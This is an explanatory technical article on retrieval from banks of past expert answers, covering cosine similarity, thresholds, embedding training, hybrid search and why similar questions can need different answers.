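# Answering new questions from a bank of past expert answers: retrieval by similarity and where it fails

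## What a bank of past expert answers is and how a system answers from it

A bank of past expert answers is a stored collection of past questions, each with the answer that an expert gave or approved. Each question and its answer form an entry. A system built on a bank looks for old questions that resemble a new one and passes their answers to a language model, which writes the reply. Researchers have built such systems for surgical patients, programmers and college applicants, among others. These systems let an expert's work on one question serve the next person who asks it, but there is a risk that the next person is asking something slightly different.

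### One question from arrival to reply

Suppose a patient who had a cataract removed three days ago types "Can I wash my hair yet?" into a hospital's chatbot. The question is realistic, since *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) lists washing hair among the topics people at an eye hospital in Bangalore asked a chatbot about after surgery.

The system first computes an embedding of the question, a list of several hundred numbers or more that places the text as a point in space. The embedding model is trained so that texts with similar meanings tend to land near each other. The system already holds an embedding of every stored question, so it can compare the new question with the whole bank in a fraction of a second. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. The system ranks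 the entries by similarity and keeps the k highest, called the top-k, where k is three for the Bangalore chatbot.

Something always comes top, even when the bank holds nothing on the subject. Many systems therefore also apply a threshold, a similarity above which an entry counts as a match. Say the threshold is 0.80 and the bank contains these four questions:

| Stored question | Similarity (invented) | Accepted? | Does its answer fit the new question? |
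|---|---|---|---|
| When can I wash my hair after the operation? | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| Should I wash my hair before the operation? | 0.86 | yes | no |
| Is a head bath allowed now? | 0.77 | no | yes |
| When can I drive again? | 0.52 | no | no |

The question about washing before the operation leads to a false hit, because the system accepts the entry although its answer does not fit. The question about a head bath (Indian English for washing one's hair) leads to a false miss, because the system rejects an entry whose answer would have served. People who work on retrieval also use the term "near miss" for a retrieved entry that is on the right subject but whose answer does not fit. The before-the-operation entry is a near miss, and the system's decision to accept it is a false hit.

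The last column of the table records validity, meaning whether a stored answer is correct and complete for the new question. The system measures only similarity and relies on it to indicate validity. As Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, similarity compares two questions, whereas validity compares a stored answer with the new question. In their example, the old and new questions both ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps, so they match perfectly, but the stored answer is the Matterhorn and the correct answer is Mont Blanc.

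Some systems then use a reranker, a slower model that reads the new question and one candidate entry together and scores the pair. The selected entries go into a prompt with the new question and an instruction to answer from those entries. A language model, called the generator, then writes the reply. Fetching relevant text and giving it to a language model before it answers is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which used a store of 21 million short passages from Wikipedia.

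If no entry passes, the system can abstain, meaning it declines to answer or hands the question to a person. How often it should abstain depends on the bank's coverage, which is the share of incoming questions for which the bank holds a valid answer.

Systems differ in how closely they stick to a matched answer. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ComRAG*, built a system for technical question sites with two similarity thresholds. Above the higher threshold, it returns the old answer unchanged, without using the generator. Between the two, it gives the generator the top-k entries as reference material. Below the lower one, it gives the generator product documentation, along with low-scoring old answers as examples of what to avoid.

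### Where banks come from

This approach predates language models. *Natural Language Processing in the FAQ Finder System* (Burke, Hammond and colleagues, 1997) described a program that matched a user's question against files of frequently asked questions from internet newsgroups and returned the stored answer. The files weren't written with every user in mind, and they contained answers to 138 of the 241 questions that people at the University of Chicago had asked the program, or 57 percent.

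Many banks still come from help desks and FAQ pages. Sneiders's *Automated FAQ Answering* presents a system of the same period that recorded each incoming question so that its maintainers could study them and write new entries. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes a similar current assistant, which takes some entries from universities' FAQ pages and others from questions its users ask repeatedly. Each entry has a score for how authoritative it is, and the entries are indexed separately from ordinary web pages.

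Community question sites such as Stack Overflow are much larger, but anyone may answer, so "expert" is a looser term there. Votes and comments only partly separate good answers from bad. Because quality varies, Chen and colleagues keep high-scoring and low-scoring question-answer pairs in separate stores. Their system also adds its own replies to those stores after a scorer has graded them. Such a bank gradually fills with text that no expert wrote, and whether an expert ever approved it depends on who or what grades it.

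Agricultural advice services have answered farmers one at a time for years, and their logs are large. *KisanQRS* (Rehman, Raghuvanshi and Kumar, 2024) draws on 34 million call records from India's Kisan Call Centres, a government telephone line. *MIRAGE* (2025), a benchmark for agricultural question answering, uses 285,393 exchanges from Ask Extension, an American service where university staff, extension educators and trained volunteers answer questions about farms and gardens.

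A hospital chatbot's bank can be built from corrections to the chatbot's own replies. The Bangalore chatbot began with hospital documents, doctors corrected its replies, and a senior surgeon chose which of the resulting question-answer pairs to add. So a bank often supplements a document collection instead of replacing it.

### How a bank differs from a document collection

Most RAG systems search documents. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes the common form, in which software splits manuals, reports or case records into chunks, embeds each chunk, and retrieves the chunks most similar to the user's question. A system that answers from a bank usually compares the new question with past questions rather than with passages of prose.

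That makes the search easier in one respect, because two people asking the same thing tend to word it more like each other than like the answer. *DoQA* (2020), a study of conversational access to FAQ forums, found that searching the stored questions put a right result first 94 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for searching the stored answers. The first figure overstates how well question search works for real users, who write their questions without seeing the original forum topic. The people who wrote the test questions could see it and usually made only minor edits to it.

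In another respect, the search is harder than a document search, which can succeed by returning several relevant texts from which the reader or the generator pieces the answer together. Burke and colleagues assumed that each question has a "right answer" in the file, and they found relevance a poor guide to it because nearly every answer within one FAQ file is somewhat relevant. Similarly, almost everything in a hospital's bank of cataract questions concerns eyes, drops, washing and dates, so a matching subject does little to identify the right answer.

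Lytinen and Tomuro (2002), in *The Use of Question Types to Match Questions in FAQFinder*, state the assumption behind every such system, that the answer to a similar old question will "likely serve as a good answer to the new question as well". They also show how easily this assumption fails, since "How did the solar system form?" and "When did the solar system form?" differ by one word but need different answers.

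Here the difference is at least visible in the wording. Cases are harder when the advice depends on a condition the entry leaves out, a problem mostly absent from document collections. The author of a manual writes for readers in general and so has some reason to state the conditions for the advice, but an expert replying to one person already knows or can see many of those conditions and has no reason to repeat them. Suppose the doctor told the first patient to wait ten days before washing her hair because her wound had needed a stitch. If the entry holds only her question and the words "wait ten days", it doesn't show the next patient or the generator that the advice depended on the stitch.

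Real entries are often this bare. The samples that Rehman and colleagues print consist of a crop, a question and an answer. One question is "Fungal attack in wheat crop", and the answer gives two chemicals and their doses. The entry omits which fungus it was, how far the wheat had grown and what the farmer had already sprayed, although the adviser on the telephone may well have asked. Ask Extension's entries are better because they may include photographs, the date and the location. In the Bangalore chatbot, the doctor who checks a reply sees the patient's demographics next to the question, but the nightly update copies only the question and the final answer. The surgeon who reviews the pairs keeps out answers meant for one patient, which is sensible but works only as far as the surgeon can recognize such answers from the pair alone.

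A bank of past answers still has advantages over documents. Expert replies address what people actually ask, in words close to theirs, and can settle matters that no manual covers. But whether an entry fits the person asking matters more than it does with documents, and the entry contains less of the information needed to judge that.

### Unsupported, ill-fitting and wrong

A bad reply can involve at least three different failures, each identified by a different comparison. Evaluators often measure error by counting "hallucinations", which doesn't show which failure occurred.

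An unsupported answer, usually called a "hallucination" in this setting, contains claims that its sources do not back. One can detect it by comparing the reply with the retrieved text. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a longer trial of the Bangalore system. A patient typed only "Reports?", and the chatbot replied, "Your test reports have already been shared with the surgical team." The chatbot had no access to patient records, so it had no basis for this claim.

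An answer can be faithful to its source and still not fit the question. For example, a patient who asks about washing their hair three days after surgery might receive advice on washing it before surgery. Every word may come from a doctor, so checking the reply against the retrieved entry would not reveal the error. Finding it requires comparing the answer with the question, including the patient's circumstances.

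A wrong answer is one that is false, whatever its sources contain. Ramjee and colleagues report that the reviewing surgeon once approved an entry giving the hospital's telephone number with an extra digit, and the chatbot gave that number to three people before anyone corrected it. Those replies were wrong even though they fitted the question and the approved entry supported them.

The failures can overlap, and an unsupported answer can be right. Lewis and colleagues found that their model correctly answered 11.8 percent of benchmark questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those answers may have drawn on clues in the passages, but others must have come largely from what the model had learned in training. Whether such an answer counts as a success depends on its use, since it would satisfy a trivia player more than a hospital that had promised replies based on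 its doctors' advice.

The trial by Sachdeva and colleagues shows how far the counts of hallucinations and corrections can differ. They found hallucinations in five of 1,992 messages, or 0.25 percent. The experts who checked the replies corrected about 18 percent of them, and roughly three-quarters of those corrections added missing information. Some corrections presumably supplied an answer where the system had replied "I don't know", which isn't a false statement. Even so, a reader who saw only the hallucination rate would greatly underestimate how often the experts found a reply inadequate.

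### Why much of the evidence comes from semantic caches

When an answer doesn't fit a new question, the problem starts with how that question was matched to an old one. Much of the data on this matching step comes from a related technology, the semantic cache, which saves money and time by returning an old answer word for word when a new question is similar enough to an old one. In the standard design that Zhang and colleagues describe, the cache stores each past question, its embedding and the answer a language model gave. If a new question passes the similarity threshold, the user gets the stored answer. Otherwise the model writes a new one, which the cache also stores.

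This arrangement is convenient for researchers because nothing happens after the match. For instance, the top tier of the cache in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) replies without calling the search engine or the language model. If the stored answer was good for its own question and is still current, a bad reply must come from a bad match. In a full RAG system, a bad reply might also come from the ranking, the threshold or the generator, and a good reply might hide a bad match that the generator ignored. Counting a cache's false hits is also useful in practice, because users get no warning of them. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) calls the results "silent factual errors".

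Embeddings behave the same way in expert banks as in caches. Two questions that need different answers can lie close together, whoever wrote the stored answer. Cache error rates don't carry over, however, because a bank's generator reads the entry before replying. It may correctly leave out the advice about the day before surgery, or it may blend that advice into an otherwise sound reply. After a miss, a cache can call the model again with a little extra computing, but a bank has no expert answer to offer, which is a reason to set its threshold lower and accept more false hits.

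A bank of expert answers also differs from a cache in how much of the original exchange it records. In the caches that Zhang and colleagues study, the stored question is the full text of a single request, so it contains everything the user told the model. A doctor or a farm adviser may have known a good deal that was never recorded in the entry, so a bank can produce ill-fitting matches of a kind that a cache test would never reveal. The standard for a correct answer can differ too. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a study of how far AI agents can safely reuse past work, tests a cache design that can score a stored answer as right when it equals what the live model would have answered, which is a reasonable test of a cache but a weak test of a hospital's advice.

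The same study comes close to the missing experiment with a cache that stores only verified answers and reuses them only when exactly the same question returns. That cache served almost no outdated answers, but it could answer only 13 percent of queries directly. A cache of verified answers that also matches *similar* questions, the design closest to an expert bank, "remains untested" in the study.

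## How stored questions are ranked against a new one

The system has already embedded every question in the bank, so it only needs to embed the new one with the same model before ranking the stored questions.

### From a new question to a ranked list

For two embeddings u and v, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of each number in u multiplied by the number in the same position in v. |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The fraction ranges from −1, when u and v point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction. Dividing by the lengths removes their influence. This is useful because, as Lopez Fune (2026) points out in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, an embedding's length may reflect things unrelated to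 meaning, such as word frequency.

Many systems scale every embedding to length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which an open model called BGE-M3 represents each text as 1,024 numbers. The program computes the dot product of the new question with every stored text, sorts the scores from highest to lowest and breaks exact ties by document identifier. The first k texts in that order are the top-k. Straight-line distance would give the same order, because the squared distance between two embeddings u and v of length 1 is 2 − 2cos(u, v). Vake, Vičič and Tošić (2026), in *Bridging the Question-Answer Gap in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried both measures on six question-answering datasets and found no significant difference.

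Three numbers per question are enough to show the arithmetic. In this invented example, the bank holds two entries:

- A, "When can I wash my hair after cataract surgery?", with embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- B, "When can I drive after cataract surgery?", with embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8)

| New question | Embedding (invented) | Similarity to A | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase of A | (0.7, 0.5, 0.4) | 0.91 | 0.78 |
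| When should I wash my hair before cataract surgery? | (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.97 | 0.63 |

The dot product of the paraphrase and A is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.86. A has length 1 and the paraphrase has length 0.949, so the cosine is 0.86 / 0.949, or 0.91. The same steps give the other three scores.

Entry A ranks first both times, but its answer suits only the paraphrase, which has the lower score. The formula allows this result, though the numbers here are invented and can't show how often it happens with real models.

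The gap between the first and second scores shows how far behind the runner-up is, but a wide gap is no evidence that the top match is right. Lopez Fune uses this gap to measure how stable a ranking is. If a small change in the embeddings, from a different wording or a new model version, shifts the scores by more than the gap, the order can flip. In his experiments the gaps shrink as embeddings get longer, although he used random synthetic vectors, which lack the structure that training gives to real ones. In the hair-washing example, the gap is 0.13 for the paraphrase and 0.34 for the question about washing before surgery, so the ranking is more stable for the question that A doesn't answer.

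### Searching a large bank faster

Exact search compares the new question with every entry in the bank. For a bank of 16,000 entries and embeddings of 1,024 numbers, this takes about 16 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop does in a fraction of a second. A bank the size of the Kisan Call Centre logs, with 34 million records, requires about 35 billion multiplications for each question.

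Approximate nearest-neighbour search reduces this computation by examining only part of the bank. One common method groups the entries into clusters in advance, finds the few clusters whose centres are nearest to the new question, and computes similarities only for the entries in them. This can greatly reduce the number of comparisons, but the search misses the closest entry if it lies just across the border in a skipped cluster. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an experiment that used exact search so that approximation errors could not be mistaken for effects of the method being tested.

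An entry missed this way may be the only one that answers the question. Many banks have only hundreds or thousands of entries, so their owners can often avoid the problem by using exact search.

### How an embedding model learns what is close

The formula compares embeddings, but training determines where they lie. Developers mostly use contrastive learning, in which they give the model a text, one partner that should lie near it and several that should not, and then adjust the model to pull the first pair together and push the others apart. Banerjee, Jain and Kulkarni (2023), in *MFBE*, a study of FAQ retrieval at the Japanese company Rakuten, write the quantity that training tries to make small, called the loss, as

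L = −log [ e^sim(x, y⁺) / ( e^sim(x, y⁺) + Σⱼ e^sim(x, yⱼ⁻) ) ]

Here x is a text such as a user's question, y⁺ is its positive partner, each yⱼ⁻ is a negative one, and sim is the cosine similarity. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, as the positive pair's similarity pulls ahead of the negatives'. (Cosines stop at 1, so in this form the loss never quite gets there.)

A positive pair in their study is a user's question and an FAQ entry that human annotators matched to it. Such labels are scarce, so they also treat a stored question and its answer as a positive pair. For negatives, they mostly use entries that match other users' questions in the same training batch, the group of examples the computer processes together. These negatives require almost no extra computation because the computer has already embedded them.

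The invented example shows why the choice of negatives matters. Let x be entry A's question and let its paraphrase, at a similarity of 0.91 to A, be the positive. If the only negative is the driving question, at 0.48, the loss is about 0.5. If it is the question about washing before surgery, at 0.97, the loss is about 0.7, and training would push that question away from A. But this happens only if the pair is in the training data. A random negative is nearly always about something else, so the model can separate hair from driving without learning to separate "before" from "after". Most of the differences a model fails to detect are, like this one, differences that its training pairs never penalised.

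Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Your Prompt Should Do More*, show how strong this effect can be. They took questions whose answers lie in known paragraphs and attached an instruction to each question telling an embedding model to retrieve the answer. The right paragraph came first for 72 percent of questions. When they added one paraphrase of each question to the texts being searched, that figure fell to 1.4 percent, because the model usually retrieved the paraphrase, whatever the instruction said. Adding unrelated questions instead lowered it only to 68.5 percent, so the size of the pool doesn't explain the drop. After they retrained the model with paraphrases among the negatives, it put the right paragraph first for 47 percent of questions. Retraining without those negatives brought no such improvement.

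A bank that matches questions with questions should rank the paraphrase first, so the untrained behaviour is a strength here. The result still points to two possible problems. Telling an embedding model which distinction to respect may do little if its training never covered that distinction, and if old questions and ordinary documents share an index, the questions may crowd out the documents.

Random negatives are too easy, so developers look for hard negatives, which are wrong texts that resemble the right one. *Data Curation and Model Souping* (2026) reports that training with 23 hard negatives per question raised a small model's mean reciprocal rank on a web-search benchmark from 0.317 to 0.379. This score is 1 when the right text always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second. Some of the gain must come from training on the benchmark's own questions.

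The usual methods for producing hard negatives, however, tend to leave out pairs like "before" and "after". *DIVER* (2025) describes instructions for a language model that writes hard negatives. For "How to grow roses", a suitable negative discusses rose-coloured lipstick or the Wars of the Roses. The instructions allow shared words but forbid any deep connection in meaning. A model following them shouldn't pair a question about washing hair before surgery with one about washing it afterwards, because the two are obviously related in meaning.

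Other developers search a collection for hard negatives and then discard the closest ones, which are often right answers that nobody labelled. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) describes a common rule that keeps a negative only if its similarity to the question is below 95 percent of the positive's. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) describes the same cutoff for a text model. In the invented example, the positive scores 0.91, so the rule keeps only negatives below 0.86 and discards the before-surgery question, which scores 0.97. Because the filter also relies on similarity, it can't distinguish an unlabelled right answer from a near miss.

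Dropping the filter isn't a solution. Dinzinger, Topi and colleagues (2026), in *WebFAQ 2.0*, collected 198 million question-answer pairs from websites' FAQ pages and trained models on a sample of them. Using the four closest wrong answers as negatives, without a filter, generally gave worse results than using random ones. On an English test drawn from a different collection, the score fell from 37.2 to 23.8 out of 100. They blame false negatives, which are right answers labelled as wrong. These are presumably common when thousands of websites answer the same questions. A bank owner who wants a model to separate "before" from "after" therefore needs experts to spend time checking the training pairs.

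### Question, answer or both

Unlike a document in a collection, each entry in a bank has a question and an answer, so a system can compare a new question with either part or both. Chen and colleagues' system for technical question sites embeds only the stored question. It attaches the answer and its quality score to the embedding as extra data, so neither affects the similarity ranking.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020) make the most direct comparison of the options in *COUGH*. They gathered 15,919 entries about COVID-19 from 55 websites, including those of the World Health Organization and the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and tested two kinds of search on the English entries. One used embeddings from BERT, an early language model. The other used BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that scores an entry by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words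 more weight. The table gives the percentage of new questions for which human annotators judged the top entry useful.

| Part of the entry compared with the new question | BM25 | BERT embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Stored question | 60.4 | 63.8 |
| Stored answer | 33.4 | 13.5 |
| Both, joined together | 56.9 | not reported |

Comparing a new question with the stored questions works clearly better than comparing it with the stored answers. The answers in this bank are long and often include material that nobody asked about, which makes their embeddings less specific. Training BERT on the bank's own question-answer pairs raised its score for matching answers from 13.5 to 52.0, still well below the score for matching questions.

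Answers were still useful as a second source. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues averaged the scores from BM25 on questions, BERT on questions and the trained BERT on answers, the top entry was useful 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 65.4 percent without the answer scores. One reason may be that some stored questions say too little. Dinzinger and colleagues give the example "Will it be painful?", taken from a foot clinic's FAQ page. The subject is clear only from the page title and the answer, which mentions a nail brace. An embedding of that question alone could match a patient's question about almost any procedure.

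Question matching probably has a smaller advantage in practice than these figures suggest, because the annotators wrote the new questions by paraphrasing stored ones. *DoQA* has the same weakness. "Useful" is also a looser standard than validity, since an entry can be useful without fully answering the question.

Banerjee and colleagues trained one model on many combinations of question, answer and category, and then embedded whichever combination worked best for each bank. On a Japanese e-commerce bank of 795 entries, the right entry came first for 59.2 percent of users' questions, compared with 23.5 percent for BM25. They chose the best combination by its accuracy on the test questions, which inflates the result somewhat. Adding the category lowered accuracy. Accuracy levelled off after about 300 labelled examples, which is encouraging for a hospital or help desk that would have to label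 its own.

Some developers of document search systems now imitate question banks. Vake and colleagues had a language model write questions that each passage could answer, then matched users' questions against those. Averaged over six datasets, the share of needed facts that the search found rose from 54 to 72 percent. Matching the passages directly worked about as well or slightly better on one web-search dataset, whose short passages shared many words with the questions. By the same logic, a bank with short, direct answers may lose less by embedding the answers than the COVID-19 bank did.

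### Adding keyword search

Embeddings can match "head bath" with "wash my hair", which share no words. They are less reliable for names, part numbers and error codes, where one character may change the answer. Keyword search has the opposite strengths, so many systems run both and combine the scores, which is called hybrid search. In *Domain-specific Question Answering with Hybrid Search*, Sultania, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe a system at Adobe that adds the cosine similarity, the BM25 score and a score for matching web hosts, each with an adjustable weight. They report that the combination performed significantly better.

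*LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026) tested retrieval on 100 questions about a history of chat messages, with five items returned for each question. Keyword search found 58 percent of the relevant items, embeddings found 55 percent, and the two together found 70 percent. Only keyword search found the main item for 20 questions, only embeddings found it for 16, both methods found it for 45, and neither did for 19. The two methods often fail on different questions, but rescaling the scores before adding them may also have contributed to the gain, according to the study. Chat messages aren't expert answers, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

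Embeddings do not always beat keyword search. On the COVID-19 bank, Banerjee and colleagues found that a general multilingual embedding model with no training on the task put a right entry first for 23 percent of questions, while the keyword method BM25 did so for 39 percent. After training, their own model reached 53 percent. A team that installs an embedding model without testing it against keyword search could end up with the less accurate method.

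Hybrid search helps distinguish "before" from "after" only if the bank contains both questions, in which case the word "before" gives the right entry a small advantage. If the bank holds only entry A, the "after" question, keyword search ranks it first, just as embeddings do, because it shares "wash", "hair", "cataract" and "surgery" with the new question.

### Rewriting the question first

All these methods take the user's wording as given, and users often write badly or leave things out. *LLMs to Support a Domain Specific Knowledge Assistant* (2025) calls this a common weakness of retrieval and recommends improving the question before the search. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual techniques. A language model can reword the question for clarity, split a message containing several questions, or add related terms. It can also write a made-up answer and search with that,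 a method called hypothetical document embeddings (HyDE).

HyDE makes most sense when the stored texts are answers or documents, since a made-up answer resembles a real one more than a question does. It should help less when the bank embeds questions, because the new question already has the same form. Even on documents, its benefit is uncertain. In tests by Vake and colleagues, it found 53 percent of the needed facts on average, compared with 54 percent for searching with the original question, and each search required an extra language model call.

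Rewording is more promising for short messages in a conversation. "Can I wash my hair yet?" doesn't mention an operation. If the chatbot has a record that the patient had a cataract removed three days ago, it can search for "When can I wash my hair after cataract surgery?", which matches entry A word for word. But if the patient is still waiting for the operation and the rewriting model rewrites the question as if it had already happened, the search returns a perfect match for a question the patient didn't ask. The similarity score can't reveal the mistake, because it compares the entry with the rewritten question. Keeping the original wording for the generator leaves some chance of catching the mistake.

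### How many entries to take

A larger k makes the right entry more likely to be included, but it also brings in more irrelevant text. In the experiment by Myntti and colleagues, before they added the paraphrases, the right paragraph ranked first for 72 percent of questions and in the top five for 92 percent. On a general-knowledge dataset, Vake and colleagues found that raising k from 1 to 10 in an ordinary document search increased the share of needed facts found from 35 to 56 percent, but reduced the share of retrieved passages that were relevant from 56 to 26 percent.

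The balance is different in a bank, where a single entry may contain the whole answer. Other entries from the same search can then add little, and they are likely to resemble the new question without answering it. On the COVID-19 bank, BERT matching on questions ranked a useful entry first 64 percent of the time, but only 46 percent of its top five entries were useful. With k set to five, the generator would have received more unhelpful entries than helpful ones on average, perhaps partly because some questions had fewer than five useful entries in the bank.

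Practical limits often determine how many passages a system retrieves. *MusT-RAG* (Kwon, Doh and Nam, 2025), which answers questions about music, allowed 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of retrieved text when comparing settings, so it used eight passages of 128 tokens, four of 256 or two of 512. Systems with a reranker can start with many more candidates, such as the 128 in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026), because the reranker shortens the list before it reaches the generator.

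Kwon and colleagues define the retrieved context as a set of exactly k passages, where k is fixed, and ranking always returns that many if the collection is large enough. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found no suitable entry in the COVID-19 bank for 35 of their 1,236 new questions and left those questions out of the tests. A working system can't leave such questions out, and ranking alone would return k entries for each, none of them suitable.

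The two-entry bank shows the extreme case. Suppose a patient asks where to park at the hospital, and the question's invented embedding is (0.1, −0.9, 0.4). Its similarity is 0.38 to the driving entry and −0.46 to the hair-washing entry. The system returns the advice on when to drive after surgery if k is one, and adds the advice on washing hair if k is two.

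## Why two close questions can need different answers

A patient who asks about washing her hair before surgery and receives the rule for after surgery may not notice the mistake, because the answer is about the right subject. She would notice if she asked where to park and received advice on driving.

Zhang and colleagues describe the gap between similarity and validity with two sets of questions. For a stored question k with embedding E(k), and a threshold τ, the sets are

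V_k = {q : the answer stored for k is valid for q}

A_k = {q : cos(E(k), E(q)) ≥ τ}

V_k is the set of new questions that the stored answer would serve, and A_k is the set of new questions that the system accepts as matches. In an ideal system the two sets are the same. A question in A_k but not in V_k is a false hit, and a question in V_k but not in A_k is a false miss. The bank's owner can change A_k by choosing another embedding model or threshold. V_k depends on the expert's answer and on the facts, so if the hospital changes its advice on washing hair, V_k changes while A_k stays the same.

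### Why moving the threshold may not help

Suppose the answer stored for k is valid for a question q⁺ and not valid for a question q⁻, but q⁻ is at least as similar to k:

cos(E(k), E(q⁻)) ≥ cos(E(k), E(q⁺))

If a threshold τ admits q⁺, then cos(E(k), E(q⁺)) ≥ τ. Combining the two inequalities gives cos(E(k), E(q⁻)) ≥ τ, so the same threshold also admits q⁻. This is true for every τ, including one chosen specifically for entry k.

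The invented scores for the entry on washing hair after surgery have this pattern.

| Threshold | Paraphrase (valid, 0.91) | Before surgery (not valid, 0.97) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | accepted | accepted |
| 0.95 | rejected | accepted |
| 0.98 | rejected | rejected |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 makes the results worse, because the system no longer answers the patient it could have helped and still gives the other a misleading answer.

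The proof covers a single entry. If the bank also holds a question about washing before surgery, that entry will probably rank first and the patient will get the right advice. A higher threshold can also reduce false hits across a whole bank if most invalid questions score lower than most valid ones. How much the argument matters depends on how often an invalid question scores higher than a valid one. Zhang and colleagues cite tests of semantic caches in which correct and incorrect hits overlap in similarity, so such cases can't be very rare.

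### What embeddings lose and what cosine leaves unused

A threshold on the cosine is only one way to use two embeddings, and a cleverer rule might do better. Zhang and colleagues set an upper limit on how much better. Let X be the full text of the stored question, the new question and the stored answer. Let Z be the embeddings of the two questions, and let Y be whether the answer is valid. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The system computes Z from X, so Z can't contain anything about validity that X lacks, and

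I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; X | Z)

The last term measures how much information the text contains about validity beyond what the embeddings, Z, provide. When it is above zero, a rule that uses only Z can't recover that extra information, however well it uses Z.

Z lacks the stored answer. In the example of the tallest mountain in the Alps, the two questions are identical, and only the stored answer, the Matterhorn, reveals the problem. Z also lacks some detail from the questions themselves, though the argument for this is less conclusive than it looks. If a model gives every different text a different embedding, it has lost nothing about the questions in principle, because a sufficiently elaborate rule could recover the words from the numbers. In practice, a detail is "lost" when its trace in the embedding is too faint for any available rule to detect. Only experiments can show how much detail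 is lost in this sense.

Zhang and colleagues planted entries in a cache, each combining a rewording of an ordinary question with extra words that changed the answer. They then compared ways of catching these entries, with each method set to wrongly reject about 5 percent of good matches. Raising the cosine threshold caught 24 percent. A classifier trained on the two question embeddings caught 61.5 percent, and adding the embedding of the stored answer raised this to 76.3 percent. A classifier using signals drawn from the entry's text caught 96.7 percent. Cosine similarity therefore left much of the available information unused, and the text provided still more. Entries planted by attackers differ from near misses that arise naturally, so the percentages may not carry over to an ordinary bank.

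Changing the formula without any training gains much less. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) divides the dot product by a different quantity, computed from the sorted numbers of each embedding. Over 11 models and seven datasets, the average correlation with human judgments of similarity rose from 65.83 to 66.12 out of 100. This gain was tiny but consistent, with improvements in 71 of 77 comparisons. The tests also measured similarity rather than validity. People would probably rate the questions about washing before and after surgery as very similar, so a formula that matched their ratings perfectly would still produce the false hit.

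### Small edits that change the answer

Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, attribute the loss of detail to how the model embeds text. It compresses each text into one list of numbers, without using the text it will later be compared with. The lost details are often a word or two long.

Adding a negation can reverse the answer a question needs, as with "Which eye drops can I use?" and "Which eye drops can't I use?" In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may not be available" in a long sentence about grants left it with a similarity of 0.98 to the original. A version that stayed affirmative but differed from the original by two words had a lower similarity, 0.96.

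*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) challenges the conclusion, which many people draw from examples like this, that embeddings can't represent negation. A reversed sentence usually keeps nearly all the words of the original, whereas a faithful restatement changes most of them. In the study's texts, shared words made up about 72 percent of the distinct words in a pair for reversals and 6 percent for restatements. With that imbalance, reversing a sentence moved its embedding less than restating it in all 180 comparisons. When the researchers matched word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

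The models' similarity scores do reflect negation, but not reliably. In the matched test, the chance that a restatement would score higher than a reversal ranged from 44 to 81.5 percent, depending on the model and task, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The unmatched test is unfair to the models, but it is closer to real use of a bank, because a patient's question may share few words with the stored question that means the same thing and almost all of its words with one that needs a different answer.

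*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied models that match text with images and found a similar difference between what an embedding contains and what the similarity score uses. Adding "not" to a description shifted its embedding in a fairly consistent direction, by 31 percent of the embedding's length. The paper concludes that the embedding contains the negation but the similarity score fails to use it correctly.

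Two questions that differ only in a number or date can need different answers. Advice for a patient three days after surgery may be wrong three weeks after it. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 questions about finance, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the investor held 20 percent in the right answer and 5 percent in the wrong one. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They did best on numbers such as 0.8, at 62 percent, and no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers.

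This task is harder than retrieving an answer from a bank, because a model must work out that 20 is more than 15. Retrieval only requires it to notice that "three days" and "three weeks" differ. The researchers left out dates as too complex, so the chance-level score isn't a direct test of years. But years are four-digit numbers, so the score is still discouraging for a help desk whose rules change every year.

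"Before" and "after" are opposites that appear in much the same sentences, and swapping them adds no word like "not" to mark the change. The closest measurement comes from *ALEE* (2026), which tests models in many languages on pairs of sentences that differ by one small edit. Explicit negation was consistently the easiest edit to detect. Models did worse when the edit replaced a word with its opposite, replaced a specific word with a general one, or swapped who did what to whom. Every model missed some edits of each type.

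The answer to "When can I wash my hair after cataract surgery?" changes if the patient adds "I had a stitch". Zhang and colleagues point out that a qualifying condition like this can change the required answer while hardly moving the embedding. The extra words in their planted entries changed the answer, and a higher similarity threshold still missed three-quarters of those entries.

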